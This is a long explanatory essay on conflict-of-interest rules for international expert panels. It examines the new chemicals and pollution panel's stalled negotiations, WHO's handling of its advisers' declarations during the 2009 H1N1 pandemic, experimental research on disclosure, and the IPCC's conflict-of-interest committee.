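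Negotiators could not agree on the draft policy. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024) records a dispute over whether to refer to WHO's procedures. A year later, at Russia's suggestion, negotiators put the whole draft in square brackets, which usually mark wording not yet agreed in UN texts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 June 2025* (2025) describes a dispute the same day over who could observe the expert committee's meetings. Several delegations feared that observers would politicise the science. One delegation replied that the Stockholm review committee routinely admits observers, and another said that the IPCC's Bureau does not.

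According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), governments at the chemicals and waste panel's founding meeting on 20 June forwarded the draft conflict-of-interest policy to its first session for further consideration. The meeting did not settle observer access either. The Plenary, made up of all member states, may decide how the expert committee's chair can invite observers. Governments will nominate the committee's members, and the Plenary will elect them. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution* (2025), a paper by two chemists who represented the Royal Society of Chemistry in the talks, notes that some governments expect lobbying from both industry and campaign groups. Closing the committee to observers would exclude both, along with scientific societies such as the Royal Society of Chemistry.

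By January 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to a few consequential phrases, which IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) sets out. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, wanted the policy to cover interests from the previous four years. For example, a toxicologist who left a pesticide company last spring might have nothing to declare under the 2023 draft, which covers only current interests. Under a four-year rule, she would have to declare her old job, and the committee could decide whether it mattered.

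IPEN also wanted to delete bracketed words that would limit disclosure to "significant and relevant" interests. Under that limit, experts would make the first judgement about their own conflicts, and the committee would never hear of interests they thought too small to mention.

### A panel without rules

The panel's first session, held in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026, did not reach the conflict policy because delegates could not agree on rules of procedure and so could not adopt an agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) traces the deadlock largely to Eastern Europe's seats on the Bureau, for which the region's states had nominated more candidates than there were places. Russia opposed any vote that its nominee might lose and insisted that the panel first adopt its own rules. By Friday, delegates had agreed on 12 of the 50 rules. Two of the report's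 three authors also worked on the paper by Allan and colleagues.

The arguments over those rules also affect industry. Some delegations wanted the option of holding expert meetings in private, and one suggestion would have required two-thirds of members to agree before an observer could speak. Such a rule would make observer status of little use to any observer, including a chemical company.

The session elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and 80% of the Bureau while no conflict-of-interest policy was in force. The 2023 draft would have had a committee examine every Bureau candidate before the election. Any policy the panel adopts later will have to deal with people who already hold their posts, which is harder than turning down a nominee.

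Álvarez Pérez called an informal meeting on the rules of procedure in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October. According to the United Nations (2026) registration page, only panel members and the European Union could take part, each with up to two experts. Companies and campaign groups therefore had no seats, although the rules will determine their access. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* counts 145 participants from 90 member states and the EU. The secretariat posted the resulting papers on 11 November and plans to explain them online on 14 December, before the first session resumes. As of early December 2026, the panel still has neither rules of procedure nor a conflict-of-interest policy.

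### Is tobacco a fair model?

Campaigners who compare chemical companies with tobacco companies point mainly to the companies' conduct. CIEL, an environmental law group, and IPEN called in 2024 for protection against undue influence by the chemical, fossil fuel and plastics industries. Allan and colleagues cite cases in which companies withheld evidence or promoted questionable information. Such conduct is a good reason to distrust unsupported claims from those companies and to demand their data, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone in the industry, because the tobacco rule also rests on the purpose of the tobacco treaty.

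The tobacco treaty's parties want people to stop smoking, while cigarette makers earn their money by selling cigarettes. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the aims of a cigarette maker's expert and the panel differ so much that her advice is worth nothing, so the panel loses nothing by excluding her. On chemicals panels, how far an industry expert's aims differ from the panel's depends on the question. About 6,000 industrial chemicals make up over 99% of the volume in commercial use, and one company may sell both a chemical under review and its replacement. Many more companies only buy the chemical and might welcome a cheaper or safer one. A ban on "industry" would exclude experts from all these companies, regardless of their interests.

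The comparison with tobacco companies fits best when a panel is assessing whether a particular substance is dangerous. The company that sells the substance is in roughly the same position as a tobacco company, and independent toxicologists can do the assessment if they have the data. The comparison fits worst when the panel is assessing whether a substitute will work in a factory, because few people outside industry have tried using one there.

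ICCA and its allies can reply that regulated firms hold most of the solutions. The ozone record supports this only in part, because the first technology panel drew mainly on companies that used CFCs, whereas ICCA represents producers. Tobacco companies now make the same argument, presenting e-cigarettes and heated tobacco as safer replacements for cigarettes, and WHO still refuses to work with them. A company should therefore not qualify for a seat just because it has a possible solution to sell. A better test is whether it would gain or lose from an honest answer to the panel's question.

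A company can share what it knows without a seat on the panel, by publishing its test results or presenting them as an observer. However, when the evidence comes only in writing, the panel's authors can't ask the company follow-up questions while they debate the wording. The panel may also lose track of who is paying whom. The 2023 draft for the chemicals panel requires declarations from authors but not from observers, so an engineer who moves from author to observer gives up her influence over the text but also her duty to disclose. A panel that relies on observers for evidence would do well to ask them for declarations too.

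Even a complete ban on company employees would not exclude commercial interests, because governments have them too. Allan and colleagues report that states that produce petroleum and chemicals opposed including pollution prevention in the new panel's mandate. Those states have seats in the Plenary by right and will nominate members of the expert committee.

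## Declaring interests: the World Health Organization and the 2009 flu pandemic

Experts normally have to fill in a declaration of interests before they start work on a panel. How much this helps depends on what the panel asks, who reads the answers and whether anyone outside the organisation can see them. In 2009 and 2010, the World Health Organization (WHO) had declarations from its flu advisers but kept them private, which badly damaged its reputation.

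### How a declaration works

On the form WHO has used for most of the years since then, experts list paid jobs and consulting from the previous four years. They also list research money, even if it went to their laboratory. They declare patents, current shares worth more than $5,000 and any position in which they represented one side of the question. They must include the relevant interests of close family and, if they know of them, of their employer. They must declare ties to tobacco companies whatever the meeting is about.

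IPEN wanted the same four-year period for the chemicals panel. The period still leaves a gap, because a virologist who stopped advising a vaccine maker five years ago need not declare that work, even if she hopes to work for the company again.

WHO staff read the form before the meeting. They can publish the expert's interest and let her take part, keep her out of the work it affects, or exclude her altogether. The other members hear about significant interests at the start of the meeting, and WHO prints a summary in the final report but normally keeps the form private. The IPCC also keeps its forms confidential, while TEAP posts its members' declarations online.

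WHO's declaration process relies on experts to tell the truth. Its spokesman Gregory Hartl called it "an honour-based system", as Sukkar (2010) reported in *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*. Staff can look up patents and the funding statements in journal articles, but a private consulting fee may not appear in any public record. Publishing the declarations helps because a colleague or a journalist may know about a tie that WHO's staff do not.

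### Guidance from paid experts

In October 2002, WHO brought influenza experts to Geneva to prepare guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a future pandemic. Two antivirals had come to market in 1999: oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, and zanamivir, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells as Relenza. Roche sent representatives to the meeting. In the guidelines, published in 2004, WHO told governments considering antivirals that they would need to stockpile them. Many countries followed this advice.

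Fred Hayden of the University of Virginia wrote the annex on antivirals. He later confirmed to Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter, who investigated the affair for the medical journal BMJ (2010) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, that Roche was paying him for lectures and consulting when he wrote the annex. GSK had paid him until 2002. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan wrote the annex on vaccines, and Karl Nicholson of Leicester University wrote a third on pandemic influenza. Both had declared in medical journals that they had received fees from Roche and GSK.

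The three men do not seem to have hidden anything. Hayden said that forms were filled out for the 2002 meeting, and the other two said that WHO required them. But WHO published none of these interests with the guidelines, and when the BMJ asked for the forms, the office of the director-general, Margaret Chan, refused. Under WHO's 2003 rules, people with a conflict of interest were supposed to stay out of the work it affected. Outsiders could not tell whether WHO had considered that rule before a Roche consultant wrote WHO's advice on Roche's drug.

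Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, defended WHO in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010). He argued that so few people had studied antivirals for flu that barring those with industry ties would "exclude the universe of expertise". He also argued that nobody had shown that Hayden or the others acted improperly. But WHO could have asked someone else to draft the annex and Hayden to comment on it.

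### A secret committee and dormant contracts

The International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, require WHO's director-general to take advice from an Emergency Committee before declaring an international health emergency. Margaret Chan, the director-general at the time, convened the first such committee on 25 April 2009, after a new H1N1 flu virus had spread in Mexico and the United States. Its members came from a roster of about 160 experts. They worked unpaid, signed a confidentiality agreement and declared their interests, according to WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009).

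WHO publicly named only the committee's chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie. The committee had 15 members and an adviser, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the review it later commissioned. The press had reported 16 secret members.

On 11 June 2009, Chan raised the alert to phase 6, the highest level, which meant a pandemic had begun. Some governments had signed contracts for pandemic vaccine that would take effect only at phase 6. The BMJ put the companies' investment in a vaccine at around $4 billion, and Sukkar cites a JP Morgan estimate that vaccine profits for 2009 came to $7–10 billion. An adviser who also consulted for a vaccine maker could therefore have helped a client by supporting phase 6.

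Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London modeller who advised the committee, told Sukkar that it never gave advice on drugs or vaccines, so he did not think commercial interests were relevant. This would be a good answer if not for the contracts, which allowed the committee to affect vaccine sales without ever discussing a vaccine. Anyone reading a declaration therefore needs to know both the panel's agenda and what will follow from its advice.

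WHO said it kept the names secret to protect members from outside influence. Mackenzie, who had advised WHO during the 2003 SARS outbreak, told the review he remembered pressure from drug companies, governments and firms that wanted to sell diagnostic tests. He thought the pressure on a pandemic committee would be "enormous" if the names were public.

This is a serious argument, but WHO did not apply it consistently. Its standing committee on vaccines, whose advice matters at least as much to manufacturers, made its members' names public and published summaries of their interests. David Salisbury, who chaired that committee, told the BMJ that secrecy might make sense for advice on bioterrorism but not for flu. By June 2010 the BMJ had identified three members of the committee whose names were secret, besides its chair. It found one of them through an online biography, and a drug company with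 good reason to look could probably have done the same. Secrecy was more effective at preventing the public from checking what members had declared than at hiding their names from companies.

### The summer of 2010

WHO was slow to respond to its critics. The accusation that it was hurrying towards phase 6 to please drug companies appeared in the press in July 2009, and WHO first answered it in December. The BMJ published its investigation online on 3 June 2010. Chan denied any conflict of interest but wrote that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry and was introducing them.

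The Council of Europe, a 47-state organisation separate from the EU, had been running its own inquiry under Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament. On 4 June a committee of its parliamentary assembly approved his report, which called the response to the pandemic an "unjustified scare" and a waste of public money. Flynn found "grave shortcomings" in how openly decisions were made and asked why WHO had not published its advisers' names and declarations. The full assembly adopted the report on 24 June.

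Both investigations established that WHO had kept relevant interests from the public. Neither showed that a payment had changed a recommendation.

Chan declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010, and WHO released the names, as it had promised to do. Five of the 15 members had declared interests, and so had the adviser. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists them:

| Expert | Declared interest | Who received the money |
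| --- | --- | --- |
| Nancy Cox | Support from the drug makers' international federation for flu work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Her unit |
| Arnold Monto | Consulting for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, under $10,000 each; a Sanofi Pasteur grant for a vaccine trial | Monto (consulting); his unit (grant) |
| Claude Thibeault | Medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association since 2004 | Not stated |
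| John Wood | Contract research for four companies and the drug makers' federation | His unit |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work for Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK | Her laboratory's parent body |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consulting for Roche, Novartis and GSK until 2007, under $7,000 in that year | Ferguson |

Four members and the adviser had ties to the drug industry, but only two of the five had received money personally. The other ten members declared no relevant interests. WHO judged that none of the interests called for even partial exclusion, and it had told the other members about them.

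One committee member advised the airlines' trade association. The press concentrated on vaccines, but the airline tie was arguably closer to the committee's work, because the committee advised on travel restrictions. In April 2009 Chan recommended that countries keep their borders open. She had good reason, since the virus had already spread too widely to contain, but a reader in 2009 would still have wanted to know about the tie.

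The list also shows how publication can improve a declaration. In the version that Sukkar reprinted the next day, Ferguson's entry named only Roche and GSK. Ferguson then sent WHO more information, and its corrected list includes Novartis. The BMJ's deputy editor welcomed the release but wanted to know what WHO counted as a conflict and how large one had to be to disqualify an expert, neither of which was explained in the list.

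### What the Fineberg review found

WHO had already asked a committee of outside experts to examine its handling of the pandemic. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee, which reported in 2011. The Fineberg review criticised WHO for lacking "sufficiently robust, systematic and open" procedures on conflicts of interest and for failing to deal promptly with the Emergency Committee members' declarations. It concluded that secrecy about the members' names had fed suspicion that WHO had something to hide. But it found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions.

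This finding is fairly convincing on the specific charge that WHO rushed into phase 6 to activate the contracts. The reviewers could see WHO's internal documents, and they heard from vaccine makers as well as critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor. They found that WHO had put off phase 6 until the virus was clearly spreading in several regions. At the World Health Assembly in May 2009, several governments had pleaded with it to wait. The experts also had reasons for alarm unrelated to vaccine sales. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died.

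The finding is weaker evidence about subtler influence. The reviewers emailed the Emergency Committee's members about their experience, and eight of the 15 replied, along with one adviser. None had noticed pressure from third parties. But people can notice a phone call from a company more easily than a change in their own judgement after years of friendly work with it. The committee also reached its views by consensus, so nobody could compare the votes of members with and without industry ties.

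The finding is even weaker for the 2004 guidelines, because none of the three experts who wrote the disputed annexes appears on the review's long list of witnesses.

Some critics doubted the reviewers' own independence. According to the BMJ, 13 of the 29 reviewers came from the same roster as the Emergency Committee, and one of them, Mackenzie, would have been judging his own committee. He resigned from the review before it finished and gave evidence to it as a witness. The reviewers published their declarations of interest with their report.

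### What changed afterwards

The review recommended that WHO disclose the names, backgrounds and relevant ties of Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them. The public could then comment while the members served a probationary period. The review also called for clear standards for disqualifying an expert, a procedure for exceptions and an ethics officer. Members could still deliberate in private, but the review argued that this made openness about their appointment more important. Of the nine people who answered the review's email, five favoured publishing the names and four, including Mackenzie, opposed it. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly urged governments to support all 15 of the review's recommendations.

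WHO soon stopped keeping committee members' names secret. When it convened its next Emergency Committee, on the MERS coronavirus, it published the members' names and posts on the day they first met (*List of Members of the IHR (2005) Emergency Committee concerning Novel Coronavirus*, 2013). It also named the members of its committees on Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox while those committees were still at work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an ethics officer reminded members of the declaration rules at the start of meetings, and WHO reported in its public statements whether anyone had a conflict. For many of its other advisory groups, WHO now posts the names and short biographies of proposed members so that the public can comment before the members start.

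Public comment is harder to arrange for an emergency, because WHO may need a committee within 48 hours. WHO could address this by collecting and publishing the interests of everyone on the roster in advance. A flu expert's ties to vaccine makers would then be public before the next pandemic started.

Governments also amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. The director-general must now tell all parties who sits on an Emergency Committee, whereas the 2005 text required sharing only the committee's views. A director-general could no longer withhold the members' names from governments the way Chan did in 2009. The new duty does not extend to members' interests, so how declarations are handled still depends on WHO's own rules for experts.

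The amendments also introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and the same committee advises on it. If governments tie vaccine contracts to that term, members with industry clients will face the same conflict of interest as in 2009.

### Does disclosure make advice better?

Most people involved in the H1N1 affair, including several of the experts with industry ties, wanted more disclosure. Disclosure seems useful because a reader who knows about an adviser's interest can allow for it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker does this and is right on average. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether real people can do the same.

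Researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for closer estimates. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was too high, and in one of these the estimator read a note disclosing this incentive directly below the advice.

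Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results and describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Here each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers with a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
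| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin jars (true average $18.16): advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coin jars: size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses (true average about $190,400): advice | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. The estimators became more sceptical, but not by enough. In the house experiment, the advice rose by about $19,000 after disclosure, but estimators took only about $14,000 more off it. Estimators who knew of the conflict earned over a third less than those who did not.

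Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest might exaggerate. She may expect the listener to discount her advice and raise her figure to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about slanting her advice because she has warned the listener.

The listener has trouble ignoring a number she has heard. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions on subjects such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

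The evidence that disclosure affects advisers is stronger than the evidence that it affects listeners. Listeners' estimates were higher with disclosure in both main experiments, but the difference could have been chance. Disclosure did significantly increase the size of their errors in the jar experiment and reduce their earnings in the house experiment. In 2019, Sunita Sah published a replication of the main adviser study from the 2011 paper. She again found that advisers slanted their advice more after disclosure, but according to the page on *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's replication database, she found little or no effect on listeners.

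Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, could be punished by listeners, or thought of themselves as professionals who put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying far too easy to detect, since advisers often knew that their advice was false and the listener or the experimenter could prove it. Real advisers with a conflict usually believe what they say, and the facts are uncertain enough that nobody can show otherwise. An Emergency Committee member who overrated the danger of H1N1 in June 2009 could point to the same alarming figures as everyone else.

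In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar experiment to study advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Members of a treaty technical panel rarely do, because the parties or the secretariat choose them for a fixed term.

None of these experiments is much like a panel. The student advisers were anonymous and earned more for each extra dollar of exaggeration, up to a limit. On a panel, an expert has to defend her figure to colleagues who know the subject and can ask for her data. More importantly, the estimators had to decide for themselves what to do about the conflict. WHO's staff can use a declaration to keep an expert out of a discussion, so nobody has to guess how much to discount her advice. Fineberg drew a similar distinction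 when he told the BMJ that disclosure may be enough for a journal article but not for expert judgement that influences policy.

Disclosure can also work earlier, when an expert decides whether to take a company's money. *Nothing to Declare*, by Sah and George Loewenstein, reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict. Ferguson stopped consulting for Roche and GSK in 2007, partly because he wanted to advise public bodies. Wood had less freedom to do the same because his institute tested vaccines for the British government, which required working closely with the companies that made them.

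## Deciding which interests are conflicts: the climate panel's policy

When an expert declares an interest to WHO, its staff decide whether it amounts to a conflict. At the IPCC, that decision falls mostly to elected scientists, who judge the authors and one another. Until 2011 the IPCC had no general policy on conflicts, which became awkward when a newspaper accused its chair of profiting from his connections.

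### The accusation against the chair

On 20 December 2009 the Sunday Telegraph, a British newspaper, accused Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, of making a fortune from links with carbon trading companies, according to Rediff's *UK daily apologises to IPCC chief Pachauri* (2010). Pachauri also headed The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), an Indian research charity, and advised several companies, including Toyota and Credit Suisse.

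TERI asked the auditors KPMG to examine Pachauri's finances. According to the news site Grist, they found that the companies had paid TERI, not Pachauri. In *The Smearing of an Innocent Man*, a column defending Pachauri, Monbiot (2010) wrote that the accounts showed him to be "scrupulous to the point of self-denial". The newspaper that had accused Pachauri withdrew its article and apologised in August 2010.

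The audit is good evidence that Pachauri did not enrich himself, although his own institute commissioned it. The audit did not settle whether payments to an expert's employer can also create a conflict, and the IPCC had no procedure for deciding that.

By then the IPCC was already under review. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, had asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures, partly because of errors in its previous assessment, including one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The council's *Climate change assessments* came out on 30 August. The reviewers mentioned the questions about Pachauri's work for energy companies but did not investigate them, because they were outside the review's mandate.

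They found that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts or disclosure for its leaders, authors or technical support staff. Only the secretariat's staff had one, because they were employees of UN agencies. Two other large scientific assessments, on ecosystems and on biodiversity, also had no such policy for their authors.

The reviewers recommended a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy" for everyone directly involved in preparing reports. They suggested borrowing from the US National Research Council, which considers, among other things, how far an author would be reviewing her own work or her employer's. They also wanted a senior person, such as a new executive director, to read the forms and decide. But according to the IPCC, governments kept the existing post of secretary, with largely the same functions, so someone else had to make those decisions.

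### Choosing the judges

The government representatives who drafted the policy looked at how other organisations decide which interests are conflicts. Their background paper, the IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), describes several arrangements. At the US National Research Council, the executive office and the lawyers decided. At Britain's Royal Society, the chair of each working group decided after a discussion at the first meeting. The International Monetary Fund had hired an outside compliance officer to read its staff's disclosures.

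The drafters proposed a committee of five conflict-of-interest specialists, appointed by the heads of the IPCC's parent bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). This would have given the committee some independence from the IPCC. Governments had already disagreed about who should sit on it, and in November 2011 they settled instead on a Conflict of Interest Committee that consists of all the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from WMO and UNEP. In the early years, 13 of its 15 members were IPCC leaders.

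Each of the IPCC's three working groups has its own elected bureau, which judges whether its authors have conflicts of interest. The committee does not read most authors' forms. The drafters reasoned that climate physicists, ecologists and energy economists have different professional customs, which their own bureaus understand best.

| Whose interests | Who judges them first | Who can review the decision |
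| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates for the IPCC Bureau, and its members | Conflict of Interest Committee | IPCC Bureau |
| Lead authors and review editors | Bureau of their working group | Conflict of Interest Committee |
| Technical support staff | Bureau of their working group | No separate appeal |

The same rules apply to the task force that develops methods for counting national emissions, which has a bureau of its own.

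The policy does not cover contributing authors, who supply material for a chapter but do not have the final say over its text. It also does not cover government delegates, who approve the summaries line by line. However, under the policy, authors should avoid approving their own text on a government's behalf.

### What the judges look for

The IPCC policy defines a conflict much as the ozone treaty does, by impaired objectivity or unfair advantage. An expert must disclose anything that might lead a reasonable person to suspect either. The policy excludes any assessment of her character or ability to stay objective, so the judges do not have to decide whether she would actually slant the text. This should make it easier to tell a colleague that she has a conflict, since saying so does not accuse her of anything.

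The policy is less clear about who must stand to gain for an interest to count as a conflict. To distinguish conflicts from bias, it describes a conflict as a case where the expert herself could gain directly and materially, and the guidance for the form adds this personal gain as a further condition. On a strict reading, an author has no conflict if her employer would profit from a report but she would not. Yet an unfair advantage for her employer would be enough under the main definition. Experts are also instructed in the guidance to declare their employers' relevant interests, so the judges would at least know about the employer's stake.

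Past interests do not count if they have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior". That wording leaves some room for judgement. A consultant whose contract ended last month may still hope for another, and a careful bureau could ask about it. WHO's form avoids this question by covering the previous four years.

### An engineer with a patent

Suppose a government nominates an engineer at a cement company as a lead author in Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions, to write part of the chapter on industry. She owns a patent on a kiln that captures its own carbon dioxide, her company pays her royalties for using it, and she holds shares in the company.

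She has to declare her job, shares and patent under separate headings on the form. She must also state who pays her travel costs and whether the work could give her a competitive advantage. If the company owned the patent, she could truthfully answer "no" to the question about intellectual property, which covers only rights she owns. She would still have to declare the patent as a relevant interest of her employer.

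The form goes to the working group's technical support unit and then to its bureau, which has two co-chairs and seven vice-chairs. If they have concerns, they must discuss them with the expert and, where appropriate, with the government that nominated her.

Her job alone would probably not disqualify her. The IPCC expects author teams to include people with different affiliations, and a finding about cement in general would affect her company no more than its competitors. The patent is a bigger problem because the chapter is likely to compare ways of capturing carbon dioxide from cement plants, and a favourable sentence about her kiln could bring in new licensees. A reasonable person who knew about the royalties could well doubt her objectivity on that comparison.

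The bureau must then look for a way to resolve the conflict. The policy gives two examples, selling the interest and recusal. She could easily sell her shares, but she may not want to give up a patent that took ten years of work. Recusal is more practical, but she would have to stay out of the chapter's whole comparison of methods, not just the paragraph on her own kiln, because her kiln looks better if the chapter overstates what competing methods cost. She would have to write about something else, such as using less cement in buildings.

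### An author with a unique contribution

But the working group may want her precisely because she has run the only full-sized plant of this kind. The policy allows an exception for a "unique contribution", and the 2023 draft for the chemicals panel largely copied that exception. The working group's bureau refers her case to the Conflict of Interest Committee. If the committee lets her stay, it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping her.

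The drafters included a waiver partly so that people from business could continue to take part. The US academies may appoint someone with a conflict if no one else with comparable qualifications is available, and the drafters remarked that it might be impossible to prove that no such person was available anywhere in the world. The waiver's "unique contribution" test is hard to apply for much the same reason.

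The engineer could instead serve as a contributing author and give the chapter's authors her plant's operating data. This would keep her out of the drafting, but contributing authors do not have to fill in the form, so the other authors would need to ask her about the patent themselves.

If the bureau rejects an expert as a lead author, she can ask the committee to review the decision. If the committee also finds a conflict that she cannot resolve, she can appeal to the full IPCC Bureau. Each decision binds her while she waits for the next review. If she is accepted, she has to report any changes in her interests every year.

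The rules are stricter for leaders. If her government had nominated her as a vice-chair of the working group, the committee would have examined her form before the election. An unresolved conflict would have made her ineligible, because the exception applies only to authors.

### What the committee has found

Published figures show no confirmed conflicts. A review by the IPCC (2016) covers the committee's first ten meetings, from March 2012 to October 2015. In March 2013 the committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's Bureau and the task force's bureau and found no conflicts. In October 2015 it reviewed 87 forms from candidates for the next term and again found none. At its 26th meeting, in February 2026, it examined 46 annual updates from sitting members, along with the working groups' reports on their own cases, and found no conflicts (IPCC, 2026). None of these accounts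 includes an author admitted under the exception.

The committee could find "no conflict" and still have concerns. In 2013 it asked one of the IPCC's co-chairs to explain how her IPCC post related to her work representing a government in the UN climate negotiations. The following April it decided that she had no conflict, but advised her not to negotiate on topics she dealt with at the IPCC. Many people would call that a conflict resolved by recusal. The committee also had IPCC leaders sit apart from their national delegations when governments approved reports. Most of the difficulties the 2016 review described concerned ties to governments, not to companies.

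The committee also had little evidence for its early findings. Most of the forms candidates had submitted by June 2015 contained only three answers of "no". The committee's chair asked governments for fuller answers, and the secretariat later wrote to the candidates. Many then supplied more information. Where a form was still inadequate, the committee used the candidate's CV. The 2016 review acknowledged that the committee had been judging conflicts "on the basis of very limited information".

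Governments have mostly responded by changing the form. In 2014 they made a small amendment to get more relevant answers, but it did not solve the problem. In October 2016 they replaced the form and amended the committee's procedures and working method. The 2024 amendment again changed only the form, moving the guidance on how to complete it into a separate note. The current IPCC policy defines a conflict the same way the 2016 policy did.

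The form used in 2015 had three broad questions and a note that financial interests under $10,000 would not normally be significant. The current form has nine headings and no such threshold. A candidate can still answer "no" throughout, but must now do so separately for patents, investments, research money and other ties, which makes it harder to leave something out by reading "relevant" narrowly.

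### Leaders who judge their colleagues

The obvious criticism of the committee is that IPCC leaders decide whether their fellow leaders have conflicts. They work together for years, and a finding against one of them would embarrass the organisation they run. An appeal is not very independent either, because it goes to the IPCC Bureau, whose most senior members sit on the committee.

The committee's working method provides some protection against its members' own conflicts of interest. Under the version adopted by the IPCC (2012), members must step aside from cases that involve themselves, a business associate or someone with whom they have a close professional connection. They must also stay out of appeals against a working group bureau to which they belong. The committee cannot meet without at least one of the two members appointed by WMO and UNEP. These rules mattered in 2015, when the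 committee's chair, Hoesung Lee, was running for IPCC chair and handed over to his deputy for the elections. Three outside specialists, whom the committee could then consult, had advised that members should not review the forms of people they were competing against. The current procedures do not mention this advisory group.

A better defence is that insiders understand the work. Someone who knows nothing about cement might not see that the engineer's patent affects the cost comparison as well as the paragraph on her kiln. But the policy also requires a judgement about what a reasonable person would think, and people who have spent years inside the IPCC are not especially well placed to judge that. The committee of five outsiders proposed in 2011 could have asked the working group to explain the chapter and then made that judgement itself. It would have been slower and would have relied on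 the working group for the technical facts, but the candidate's colleagues would not have made the final decision.

The working group bureaus face a more practical temptation to decide that a conflict is manageable, because they also select the authors. In comments that the IPCC (2026) compiled for governments, Bureau members Sonia Seneviratne and Robert Vautard argued that finding a conflict after selection is extremely disruptive, since changing one author upsets the balance of the whole team. They wanted nominees to submit their forms at the start.

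Saudi Arabia and several other Bureau members opposed this. They pointed to the thousands of nominees and feared that experts from developing countries would face another obstacle. They also thought that early forms could lead to people being rejected for the sector they work in. The cement engineer's case shows why this is a fair concern. A bureau that saw her employer's name before considering her work could choose someone else, and she would never learn that her job was the reason. If the bureau selects her first, it has to discuss the patent with her and consider recusal. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, similarly said that early submission implies exclusion as the only solution.

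Bureau members agreed more readily that the present system needs clearer guidance. Some called it opaque, and Seneviratne and the IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz said that practices differ enough between working groups to result in unequal treatment. The engineer might therefore get a different answer from another working group. Governments disagreed about the remedy at their meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. Germany wanted a uniform and transparent process, while Saudi Arabia opposed standardising the working groups' procedures, according to submissions collected by the IPCC (2026). Russia wanted more ways to resolve a conflict without excluding the expert. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that governments left the whole review of the IPCC's procedures to future sessions.

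### Forms that outsiders cannot check

The IPCC keeps the forms and the records of its decisions confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle in which the expert took part. The sixth cycle ended in 2023, so its authors' forms are due to be destroyed in about 2028. When the IPCC's drafters looked at WHO's rule in 2011, it was to keep declarations for at least ten years.

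This confidentiality has a reasonable purpose. Authors are unpaid, and some might refuse to serve if they had to publish their investments. The form also covers the interests of adult children, siblings and close colleagues, who did not volunteer. An expert who expects privacy may tell the judges more. The InterAcademy Council had suggested confidential forms.

But confidentiality prevents anyone outside the process from noticing what an expert has left out. WHO corrected one flu adviser's incomplete entry after it published the list in 2010. A competitor of the cement engineer would probably know about her patent, but he could point out that she hadn't declared it only if he could see her declaration. Confidentiality also hides successful recusals. The committee has to publish a conflict only when it lets an author stay under the exception, so if the engineer agreed to keep out of the cost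 comparison, readers would not know that she had a conflict or that the bureau had dealt with it.

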